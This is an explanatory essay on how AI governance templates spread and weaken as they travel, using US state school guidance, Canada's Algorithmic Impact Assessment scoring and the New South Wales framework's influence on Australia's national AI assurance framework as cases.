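# How AI governance templates spread from cities, states and agencies to national policy and international standards

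## How a policy template travels, and how to tell whether its substance survived

Wyoming's state guidance on AI in schools contains word-for-word text from a template by TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance for school systems. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues found in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) that West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template.

In AI governance, a template is a document written for others to reuse, such as a questionnaire, a checklist, a model policy, a contract clause or sometimes a whole statute. Cities, states and single agencies wrote many of the early templates, and national governments and standards bodies later adopted some of their material. Political scientists call this spread from one government or organisation to others diffusion. A requirement can undergo dilution as it spreads, meaning that it loses its binding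 force, outside checker, publication or consequences while the wording around it stays much the same.

### What the documents are, and who has to obey them

An AI assurance framework is a procedure an organisation uses to show, with evidence, that an AI system is safe and lawful enough to use. An algorithmic impact assessment is a narrower, structured questionnaire about who a system could affect and how, which officials usually complete before deployment. A checklist is an even shorter list of points to confirm, with little room for evidence. A standard is a document that a recognised body agrees and publishes so that many organisations do something the same way. It may define a vocabulary, a test, a product or the way an organisation manages its work.

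Documents with the same title can differ in legal force. A questionnaire binds a department if a statute, directive or budget rule orders the department to complete it, but an identical questionnaire on another government's website is only information. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, records whether each provision is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. It also distinguishes duties that agencies owe to their superiors in government from rights that affected people can invoke. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it disclaims any enforceable right. An agency that skips the notice has ignored an instruction, but the resident who never received it cannot rely on the framework to complain.

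A voluntary template can also become binding later. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines began as a voluntary technical standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, and the US Department of Justice later wrote them into its rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Memon and colleagues cite this case to show that guidance can become law, and add that organisations often comply before then because they expect enforcement. A non-binding template can therefore still have an effect, but that effect depends on what its readers expect to follow.

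### ISO/IEC, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

Three bodies of text come up again and again in this history, and they differ sharply in force.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the two main international standards bodies. National standards bodies are the voting members of their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation runs its processes (policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits), not how well a product must perform. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets 42001, and it can be certified even if its AI system is mediocre, so long as it runs the required processes. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, a tender or a contract demands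 it. ISO and the IEC hold copyright in their standards and sell most of them, so a government cannot simply paste the clauses into its own policy.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out the context and the risks), measure (test and track them) and manage (act on them). Each is divided into outcomes that an organisation can aim for. Use is voluntary, the text is free, and there is no certificate or pass mark. Other documents can give the framework more weight than NIST did. Alabama's model policy for schools, which Memon and colleagues quote, has each district commit to a risk register of AI systems "not in compliance with the NIST framework". That is an odd test,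 because without a pass mark a district has no obvious way to decide which systems fail.

The EU AI Act is a law that applies directly in every member state. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties phase in over several years. Most of them apply to high-risk systems, chiefly AI in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out that assessment itself. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act also gives voluntary standards legal effect, because a provider that follows the European standards adopted for the purpose is presumed to meet the matching requirements.

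### Why governments copy

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews four explanations for why a policy spreads between countries. Under learning, a government draws on its own record and its peers' experiments. Under competition, it matches rivals' policies to attract investment or trade. Under coercion, a stronger state or a lender attaches conditions, such as aid in return for budget cuts. Under social construction, which others call emulation or imitation, experts and international organisations define what a proper government does, and governments conform.

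Competition is easiest to see in tax. Countries that want mobile capital have to watch their rivals' rates, because investors can connect tax policy directly to their returns. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons make this point in the conclusion to a later book, and report strong support for competition and emulation. They are much less convinced by learning, because they think governments would need too much information to learn the way economics textbooks describe. They say emulation fits policies whose effects are hard to trace, such as privatisation. North Dakota's school guidance, which builds on North Carolina's implementation roadmap, may be a case of learning, but the citation alone doesn't show whether North Dakota's officials checked how the roadmap had worked before using it.

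In a related argument from 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell held that, past a certain point, organisations in the same field grow alike for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, a podcast guide to the paper, describes this as a search for power, legitimacy or social fitness, whatever the effect on performance. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their cases. The New York public television station WNET, short of money after the Reagan administration cut public funding, hired consultants who recommended a more top-down structure that would "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern", and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

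In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the 1983 paper's legacy, Powell (2023) reduced the theory to a set of conditions. Where competition on performance is weak, organisations in a well-structured field tend to converge if they share a regulator, if success is ambiguous, or if professionals set norms and certify people. AI governance closely fits the condition about ambiguity. When an impact assessment prevents a harm, nobody sees the harm, so an official choosing between two assessments has little to go on except who else uses them. Powell also listed mechanisms that the 1983 paper had missed, including proselytising, in which somebody champions and broadcasts a model. That describes TeachAI better than any of the four standard explanations, which focus more on the government that adopts a policy than on the organisation that distributes it.

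A government's reason for copying a template probably affects what survives. A government under coercion will keep whatever the stronger party inspects. One that competes for investment has a motive to trim the costly duties. One that wants to look up to date needs the template's headings and vocabulary but not an auditor. In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations that adopt a structure for its legitimacy tend to protect it by "building gaps" between that structure and their actual work. These are expectations, not findings about AI rules, and a single government may have several motives at once.

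### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Two policies can look alike without any contact between their writers, who may have faced the same administrative problem or worked from the same few terms. For this reason Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, do not infer borrowing from similar national registers. The writers may also have read the same document. Nearly every US state's school guidance covers data privacy, but 29 of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues studied cite the same federal student-privacy law, which is enough to explain the overlap. Diffusion in the strict sense, as Fabrizio Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* defines it, requires interdependence, meaning that one government's choice affected another's.

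Evidence of that comes in four grades.

- **Acknowledgement in the text.** The borrower names its source. Wisconsin presents part of its school guidance as "borrowed from" Washington. Long runs of identical wording belong here too, even without a credit, because two offices do not independently write the same paragraph. Dates then have to settle who copied whom, or whether both copied a third party.
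- **Official statement.** A minister, an agency or a legislative report names the source somewhere outside the document. This is good evidence that officials had the earlier text in view, and weaker evidence about which parts they used.
- **Shared authors.** The same people or organisations worked on both texts. That establishes a channel without showing that anything passed through it. It can also expose apparent independence: Code.org and Digital Promise, two of the nonprofits that states cite most often, co-wrote TeachAI's toolkit, so a state that cites all three has fewer separate sources than its reference list suggests.
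- **Likeness only.** The texts share topics, structure or vocabulary and nothing else connects them. This is a reason to look further, and no more.

Acknowledgement, official statement and matching wording count as documented borrowing. Shared authorship on its own is a strong hint.

The school-guidance study is a useful worked example because it measured borrowing in more than one way. Memon and colleagues collected the latest AI guidance from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico, a total of 1,539 pages. They searched it for links, names of known organisations and laws, and mentions of other states. After they discarded links to a state's own website, mentions of AI products and similar noise, 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources remained. One author then read every passage that cited another state and classed it as either an explicit adoption, where the state takes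 something specific from the other and credits it, or a reference, where it only points the reader there.

The study counted 61 citations between states, from 21 of the 36 jurisdictions, and only 8 were explicit adoptions. The other 53 comprised 36 footnotes or reference-list entries and 17 items in lists of resources. The citations cluster on early publishers, mainly Oregon (August 2023), Washington and North Carolina (both January 2024). California also published early, in September 2023, but only four states cite it. Neighbouring states were no more likely to share sources than distant ones. On average, two states shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited.

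Judging by those numbers, states mostly acknowledge one another and write their own guidance, but comparing the wording reveals a common source that counting adoptions between states would miss. Memon and colleagues matched each state's text against TeachAI's and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrases overlap, so one copied sentence of thirty words produces twenty-one of them, and the larger figure measures the volume of shared text rather than separate acts of copying. Citations also hint at the common source, since 28 of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, but a citation doesn't show whether a state copied a whole page or only mentioned TeachAI in a footnote.

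The study has limits that affect how far to trust the map. It uses only the current version of each document, so it would miss a passage that a state borrowed in 2023 and rewrote in 2026. It also doesn't adjust for the extra time that older documents have had to collect citations. Shahan Ali Memon, the first author, discloses having co-written Washington's guidance, one of the most cited texts in the study. These limits don't undermine the main contrast between 8 credited adoptions and thousands of matching phrases.

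### Five questions to put to the original and the copy

Proof of borrowing leaves open whether anything of value made the journey. To find out, one can put the same five questions to the original and to the copy:

1. Who must comply?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. Who checks?
4. What is published?
5. What happens on failure?

Suppose a city writes a one-page checklist for AI systems that help decide housing-benefit claims, with five headings: Purpose, Data, Human review, Complaints and Sign-off. A state government then issues its own version under the same headings and thanks the city on the cover.

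| Question | The city's checklist | The state's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every city department | Agencies "are encouraged" to use it |
| Trigger | Before launch, and again after any change of vendor | "At an appropriate stage" of the project |
| Who checks | The city auditor, who can refuse to sign | The project team |
| What is published | The completed form, within 30 days | Nothing; the team keeps the form on file |
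| What happens on failure | The treasurer withholds payment from the vendor | No provision |

Under "Human review", the city's version requires an official with power to reverse the decision to look at every refusal. The state's version suggests that teams consider whether human review is appropriate. "Sign-off" has become a self-assessment that the team using the system completes and nobody outside the team checks. The state's version requires nothing new of any agency, but a program that compared headings would find a perfect match, and a researcher counting acknowledged borrowings would correctly record an explicit adoption.

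The state's officials may have acted in good faith. The city's duties depend on particular offices, such as an auditor with authority over departments or a treasurer who can stop a payment. If the state has no equivalent, its drafters have to find a substitute, create a new power (which may take legislation) or soften the wording, which is by far the easiest option. Headings copy well because they don't depend on any office. A template can also get stronger as it travels, since a legislature may take a voluntary checklist and add a regulator and a fine.

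Copying cannot weaken a template that imposes no duties. TeachAI is a nonprofit and cannot bind a school district, so Wyoming could reproduce its text exactly without losing any legal force. Verbatim wording is excellent evidence of borrowing, but it doesn't show whether a requirement binds anyone.

Gaikwad and colleagues trace US federal rules on agencies' own use of AI, which show where the questions need care. From December 2020, agencies had to keep inventories of their AI uses. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement, in April 2025, kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out. Someone who asked only whether the government still published information about its AI would have seen no change, because the inventories continued. The question about publication therefore has to cover what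 affected people are told as well as what appears on a website. The question about failure has to cover who can trigger the consequence, because an appeal is of little use to a person who never learns that AI played a part in the decision.

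## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: an openly licensed questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use software to make or help make official decisions about people. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets administrative rules for the federal government, introduced this requirement in 2019 through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Anyone can reuse the questionnaire under its open licence, but the directive that requires the safeguards binds only Canadian federal institutions.

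### How the questionnaire came about

The Treasury Board Secretariat started drafting a white paper on AI in October 2016 and began work on the directive a year later, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. In January 2018 it held a first workshop with more than 100 participants from across government. Alex Benay, then the government's chief information officer, told a parliamentary hearing, transcribed on openparliament.ca, that his staff put their drafts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, "for the world to see". Two Canadian researchers, McKelvey and MacDonald, objected that the government asked for opinions while it was already writing its policy at speed, and that this undermines trust in consultation, according to Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien*.

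In April 2018, in the middle of this work, the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of AI, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). The report proposed a five-part process for public agencies, modeled partly on environmental impact statements. An agency would assess its own systems, open them to outside researchers, tell the public about them before acquiring them, and invite comments. Government would also give affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

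Canada's first assessment was not based on the published AI Now report. Université Laval's summary dates it to March 2018, a month before the report, and that version already rated systems on five factors. But the project's stated goals closely resemble AI Now's. Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Secretariat, listed three in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an outline for a machine-learning conference later that year. The first was to increase "capacity to evaluate the impact of automated decision systems", so as to catch problems such as breaches of procedural fairness. One of AI Now's four goals was to increase agencies' capacity to evaluate their systems, so as to catch problems such as breaches of due process. Corriveau's third goal, openness to public consultation and external review, is close to AI Now's third and fourth. The likeness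 is strong, but it doesn't establish borrowing, because the shared phrases are short and Corriveau credits nobody. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* cites AI Now and an earlier article by the law scholar Andrew Selbst for the general idea, and describes Canada's tool as a "checklist-style version".

Whether or not the directive descends from AI Now's design, it is weaker in four ways and stronger in one. It gives outside researchers no continuing access, and the department instead picks an expert to review the system. It requires disclosure shortly before the system goes live, whereas AI Now wanted it before the agency had committed to anything. It has no public comment period, although the questionnaire gives a few points for consulting people. Clients can contest a decision through existing appeal routes, but they cannot contest the assessment. Karanicolas (2019),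 in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, called the transparency provisions "a game-changer" but still asked for a proper procedure for complaints about biased or faulty systems. The directive is stronger because it ties duties to the system's score, which none of AI Now's five elements does. Under AI Now's process, an agency could find that its system was very dangerous without acquiring any new obligation.

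### From answers to a level

Corriveau called scoring "currently our greatest challenge" and said his team had tried two methods and liked neither. The prototype, preserved as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions and gave five separate scores, for matters such as procedural fairness and complexity. Later versions add everything into a single total. An early one had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, the measures a team has taken to reduce the risk. A later one had 51 and 34, and the current one, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 and 41.

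Suppose a department wants software that sorts disability-benefit claims and recommends which to refuse. The right-hand column gives invented answers for it.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |

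The calculation then has three steps.

1. Add up the mitigation points. The maximum is 77, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for measures such as data checks, audit trails and privacy protection. The example team earns 62, or 80.5%.
2. Compare that share with 80%. Below 80%, the raw score stands. At 80% or above, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. The team qualifies, so 95 becomes 80.75.
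3. Divide by the 169-point maximum and find the bracket. Level I runs to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. The example comes to 47.8%, which is Level II.

With one mitigation point fewer, the team would have had 79.2%, no deduction and a final score of 56.2%, which is Level III. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, attaches these duties to the levels:

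| Level | Expert review | Notice to the public | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | Not required | None |
| II | At least one expert | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Not required | None |
| III | At least one expert | The same, plus published documentation about the system | A human makes the final decision | The department's top official |
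| IV | At least two experts | As at Level III | As at Level III | The Treasury Board |

A single mitigation point can decide whether a person has to make the final decision on each benefit claim. The mitigation threshold matters only for some systems. It can lower a system from Level III to Level II if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if it is between 76% and about 88%. But the team that wants to launch the system also answers the mitigation questions, and it can see the scoring rules.

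The Secretariat instructs anyone who doesn't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient on risk questions, because a team that never found out about a risk gets a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. The weights are a little surprising, because the questions about data can contribute 55 points, slightly more than all the questions about effects on people's rights, health and income combined.

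The process includes some checks. Departments have to keep documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it. They complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, and they must update it when the system's function or scope changes. They must publish the completed assessment at every level, and from Level II upward they must also publish an expert's review or a plain-language summary of it. The department chooses whether the expert is an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or a government specialist, though at Level IV a government specialist has to come from one of three named federal bodies, such as Statistics Canada. The department can also satisfy the expert-review rule by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

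### Where the questionnaire went

The Secretariat built the questionnaire for others to copy. It released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and redistribute software as long as they keep the licence notice. On the page that hosts the tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, officials invite outsiders to use it and ask for attribution.

Two international organisations have shared the questionnaire. OECD (2019) included it in a toolkit for public-sector innovators, noting that it was written for the Canadian directive "but it can be applied elsewhere". The Inter-American Development Bank lists it as *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* in a catalogue of open-source code for governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, and offers help with installation. Both entries credit Canada, but neither names a government that has adopted the tool, so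 they show only that it was distributed.

Evidence of adopters is thin. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, three members of the Secretariat's own policy team, wrote in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that public bodies in other jurisdictions had drawn on the directive as a best practice, but they named none. According to a transcript from the Institute for the Future of Work, a speaker explained the Canadian system at a British parliamentary group's event, which is evidence of interest but not of adoption. Questionnaires about a system's effects on people are common (the Dutch human rights assessment and the template in ISO/IEC 42005 are two others), so a similar format alone is weak evidence that one was based on Canada's.

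In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a review for the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye observed that a Dubai government tool and one from Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology resemble Canada's because all three turn a self-assessment into a number. The World Privacy Forum is sometimes cited for the claim that Canada's model reached Dubai and Ghana, but its review describes only a resemblance. Kaye worried that people misread the scores from tools of this kind, especially where the documentation is poor.

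The closest counterpart is in the US federal government, where the Chief Information Officers Council published an assessment for agencies under the same name. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes the two side by side. The American one is meant to help agencies "begin to assess risk" and has officials reflect on effects on rights, health, the environment and the economy. In Canada, the final level determines which mitigation steps the department must take. The American assessment doesn't tie its results to required steps in this way, whether or not it was based on Canada's questions.

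No documented copy outside Canada kept the link between a system's score and the duties that follow from it. This is because the licence covers only the software, which contains the questionnaire, its points and the four score brackets. The duties are in an appendix to the directive, which rests on Canadian law. The answers to the five questions differ greatly between the software and the directive.

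| Question | Under the Canadian directive | Downloaded and used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal departments, with a few exclusions such as the Auditor General | Nobody, unless the adopting government issues its own order |
| Trigger | Before a system goes live, and after changes to its function or scope | The user's choice |
| Who checks | An expert at Levels II to IV, and senior officials at Levels III and IV | Nobody |
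| What is published | The assessment, and at least a summary of the expert's review | Nothing; the answers stay in the user's browser |
| What happens on failure | Measures under the Financial Administration Act | Nothing |

A foreign official who completes the questionnaire still gets a result, such as "Level III", and a link to the requirements that would apply to a Canadian department. The only ready-made way for organizations outside the directive's scope to adopt those requirements is to sign an agreement with the Secretariat, which the directive allows for Canadian federal agencies and state-owned corporations.

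### The record at home

For the first two years, departments hardly used the tool. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper's finding from that February that the government had published only one assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. The Department of National Defence had used two AI-based services to recruit executives without assessing either. It explained that AI had not made the final hiring decisions, but the directive's definition covers technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment. The department did not use a stronger defence, which was that the directive then applied only to services for people outside government and exempted internal matters such as staffing.

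Bitar and colleagues counted five published assessments at the time of their review. They attributed the low number to the pandemic, a lack of awareness in departments and the start date. The Government of Canada's 2021 text applied only to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so departments did not have to assess older ones. By August 2024, Kaye counted 22 published assessments. Nearly half came from the immigration department, and others came from the transport, employment and veterans' departments and the federal police.

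The immigration assessments have been useful to the people they concern. William Tao, a refugee and immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told the World Privacy Forum he was surprised when the department published an extra analysis alongside its assessment of a triage tool for youth work permits. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants. They had asked for such documents before with little success.

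In November 2025 the government published its first AI register, a public list of the AI systems that federal institutions use or are developing. The register is the closest thing to a total against which to compare those 22 assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) coded all 409 entries for what they disclosed about the data, the officials' discretion and the uncertainty of the results. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register, and about 86% of the systems are for government employees. Few entries show a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a tracking project at Western University in Ontario, which found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about a dozen.

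Neither figure is a compliance rate. The directive covers only systems in production that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It doesn't cover a chatbot that summarises meetings, or most of the register's systems still in development, which make up 44% of the list. Nobody has published a count of the tools that needed an assessment and lacked one, so the 4% could reflect anything from mild neglect to wholesale evasion.

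The border agency's register entry for SSAName3, a name-matching tool that helps flag high-risk travellers, lists 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system's entry, but includes almost nothing about how officers interpret its flags. Chinook, which immigration officials have used to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, does not appear under that name, though Das and colleagues allow that it may be listed under another. They argue that the register presents AI as reliable tooling and leaves out the human judgment around it, so applicants can see that a system exists but not how to contest what it does.

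### The government's revisions

The Secretariat has responded to its critics mostly by changing the rules. In October 2021, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* (Reevely, 2021) reported that internal reviewers had warned in an unpublished report that the directive's scope was too narrow. Amendments in April 2023 extended the directive to internal services and required departments to test the model itself for bias as well as its data. They also required departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Earlier versions had left the timing of the assessment unclear and had not required departments to publish anything about the review. In February 2024 the Secretariat released an assessment of its own hiring pilot, the kind of use that National Defence had left unassessed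 three years earlier. The assessment is listed on the Government of Canada's open-data portal.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2024) rejected the argument that having a human decision-maker takes a system out of scope. A further revision in June 2025 added testing, monitoring and senior-level accountability, and more detailed questions in the tool. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the date by which existing systems had to comply, which would close the gap for older software. The register came out in November 2025, seven months before that deadline, so the findings in *Bureaucratic Silences* don't show whether departments met it.

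During the third review, outside groups asked the Secretariat for a public list of automated systems and for stronger oversight. The register provides that list. Officials call it a minimum viable product and have promised to replace it with a better one. They compiled it from existing sources, including the published assessments, so some of its gaps come from those older documents.

Oversight has changed less. Penalties can range from mandatory training to fines for individuals and limits on an institution's authority, but Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the directive. Benoit Deshaies, one of Bitar's co-authors and an overseer of the questionnaire, told the World Privacy Forum in 2024 that assessments tend to be more robust when departments work with his team, which no rule requires. None of the ten changes that he and his co-authors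 proposed in the third review concerned enforcement.

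## New South Wales to the Australian national framework, and back

Since March 2022, government agencies in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, have had to assess their AI systems against a state questionnaire. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework that credits this questionnaire by name, so the borrowing is much better documented than any foreign use of Canada's tool. The national framework covers most of the same topics but turns nearly all of the state's requirements into recommendations. By 2026 New South Wales was rewriting its own rules to match the national ones.

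### The 2022 questionnaire

An automated system at Revenue NSW, which collects the state's taxes and fines, had recently emptied the bank accounts of some vulnerable people because it had too little human oversight, according to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. Ian Oppermann, then the state's chief data scientist, led work on a response.

The result, the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework*, has 25 questions. The last is about procurement, and the rest fall under five principles that the state's AI ethics policy had already made mandatory: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. Each possible answer comes with an instruction. If the team never considered a system without AI, it must stop and talk to whoever owns the policy or service. If people have no easy, cheap way to appeal an AI-informed decision,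 the team must pause and create one. If the system could cause significant or irreversible harm even after safeguards, the team needs clear legal advice and an ethics committee's approval before continuing.

Several questions also offer the answer "it's better than existing systems". This is sensible in principle, since a flawed algorithm may replace a worse manual process, but it gives the team an easier route. While a team whose data don't reflect the affected population has to pause and fix the gap, a team that answers that its system is better than the existing one only has to consult the people concerned and "may need to" ask an ethics committee.

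The team also rates the listed risks on a five-step scale. A sign displaying drivers' speeds is low risk, a public-facing chatbot is midrange, a loan system that refers exceptions to a human is high, and a system that reviews benefit eligibility without human input is very high. The ratings for residual risk, the risk that remains after the team's safeguards, matter most. The team must treat any question it cannot answer as a midrange risk.

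Four officers must complete the assessment or confirm its result. One is responsible for the use of the system's output, one for the project's outcomes, one for its technical performance and one for its data, and no one may hold two of these roles. This is still self-assessment, but a project manager cannot sign off the whole assessment alone.

An agency must also send its assessment to a state review committee in any of three cases:

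- the Digital Restart Fund, a state fund for technology projects, pays for the project;
- the project costs more than A$5 million;
- the residual risk is midrange or higher.

The committee can only recommend changes. An agency that rejects a recommendation should write down why.

High residual risk makes a project slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The team needs project-specific legal advice, as it would for a midrange project. If the system acts on live data, the team must run a pilot first, monitor it and hold a formal review afterwards. If the project continues with high or very high risk, the team must plan regular external audits. A fully automated benefits review could therefore go ahead under the 2022 rules if the lawyers cleared it and the agency was willing to overrule the committee.

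### The "soft stick"

At a security conference in Melbourne later in 2022, Oppermann said agencies would face no tangible punishment for ignoring the framework, Sadler reported in *AI framework is a ‘soft stick’ to guide govt*. But if you skip the assessment or the committee's recommendations and something goes wrong, he said, you are "on your own". He called this "a soft stick". Such a threat works only on officials who expect a failure to become public.

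The framework had more force over companies that wanted the state's business. When the government was buying a face-matching service to let people renew their working-with-children background checks without visiting an office, officials applied the framework to the shortlisted vendors so that the risks they identified would "carry across the vendor threshold into government", as Oppermann put it. The framework doesn't bind suppliers, but a bidder for a sensitive contract has good reason to cooperate.

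The review committee seems to have made a difference to the projects it saw. In its first year it passed about a dozen, including the face-matching service, and Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that all of them needed changes to pass. But it saw few projects, with only 14 outside reviews in the first eighteen months, according to documents that the trade publication iTnews obtained under freedom-of-information law and reported in *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*. In March 2024 the state's ombudsman confirmed 275 AI and automated decision tools in the public sector and identified another 702 from open sources.

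Those figures don't give a rate of evasion, because many of the tools may have been older, low-risk or ordinary commercial software, which is exempt if the agency doesn't customise it. Sources also differ on whether the scheme covers older systems. iTnews described it as not retrospective, whereas the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) told the state parliament that it also covered "existing operational systems".

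The same parliamentary answers show the weak point, which was self-assessment. Unless a project was expensive or drew on the Digital Restart Fund, the team's own rating of its remaining risk determined whether it went to the committee. Abigail Boyd, a member of the state parliament, said police officials had told her they had done no bias testing on a facial recognition technology that had shown racial bias in American examples. She asked whether the police had simply assessed it themselves as not risky, and the department suggested that she ask the police.

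### What the national framework kept

In June 2023 the ministers responsible for data and digital matters in each government committed to a consistent approach, and a working group chaired jointly by the federal and New South Wales governments drafted the framework, according to the auditing firm BABL AI. The ministers published it as the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) on 21 June 2024.

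There is strong evidence that the national framework borrowed from New South Wales. It presents the state's questionnaire as an example of a self-assessment model and lists it among six publications that its drafters drew on "extensively". In July 2024 the NSW Government announced that the state's safeguards had "formed the foundation for a national model". "Foundation" may overstate the state's share, because the list also includes five other publications and the existing practices of every government involved. The drafters also call New South Wales the first government in the world to mandate an assurance framework for AI. That is true only if Canada's compulsory impact assessment, which applied to new systems from April 2020, doesn't count as one.

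The framework has two parts. The first sets out five "cornerstones": governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. The second lists practices under Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which the federal industry department and Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, wrote in 2019. Many of these practices have counterparts in the state's questionnaire, though the two documents use different verbs.

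| Subject | New South Wales, 2022 | National framework, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a system | "must be assessed against the Assurance Framework" | "should be assessed and managed on a case-by-case basis" |
| Alternatives to AI | If the team considered none, "do not proceed any further" | "consider whether the use of AI is preferable" |
| Privacy impact assessment | "pause the project until you have completed" one | Such assessments "may assist" |
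| Pilot | "you must pilot the project first", if midrange harm remains | "should evaluate AI systems in small-scale pilot environments" |
| Outside review | "must be reviewed by the AI review body" | "should also consider oversight mechanisms for high-risk settings" |

The national text uses the firmer "will" almost only where governments promise to obey laws that already bind them, such as those on privacy, discrimination and human rights. The five questions give much the same result.

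| Question | New South Wales, 2022 | National framework, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | State agencies, but not local councils | No agency directly; each government writes its own policy |
| Trigger | Any AI system except uncustomised commercial products, at every stage of a project | Each government decides, with some suggested signs, such as a vendor describing its product as AI |
| Who checks | Four officers, and the committee for some projects | Each government decides |
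| What is published | Nothing automatically, though the public can request the assessment under information-access law | Governments should tell affected people about AI and keep a register of its uses |
| What happens on failure | No penalty | No provision |

Calling all of this dilution would be a little unfair, because the New South Wales document instructs project teams, while the national one is an agreement between governments that have no authority over one another's agencies. The national framework leaves specific policies to each government. It did not weaken the duties in New South Wales, which continued to apply there. It also has some things that the questionnaire lacked, such as the register and a practice of being ready to switch off a system whose problems nobody can fix. But a government that adopted only the national framework would get a list of subjects to write rules about,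 and would still have to create the triggers and the reviewers itself.

### Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory

Copies made directly from one jurisdiction to another kept more of the original. Western Australia made its AI assurance framework compulsory in March 2024, three months before the national agreement. The framework has five principles, and projects go to an advisory board if midrange or higher risk remains, if they cost more than A$5 million, or if the state's digital capability fund pays for them, iTnews reported. New South Wales has an equivalent of each of these triggers.

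The money threshold is the most telling match. Laura Christie, the New South Wales government's chief information and digital officer, had told the state parliament that A$5 million was roughly the level at which the state's existing process for scrutinising technology spending began. The figure reflected one state's budgeting rules and had no connection with AI. Western Australia may have had its own reasons for using the same figure, but because the other two triggers also match, it looks like copying. Oppermann joined Western Australia's advisory board several months after the state released its framework, according to How's *WA govt names inaugural AI advisory board members*, so his seat there doesn't show that he helped write it.

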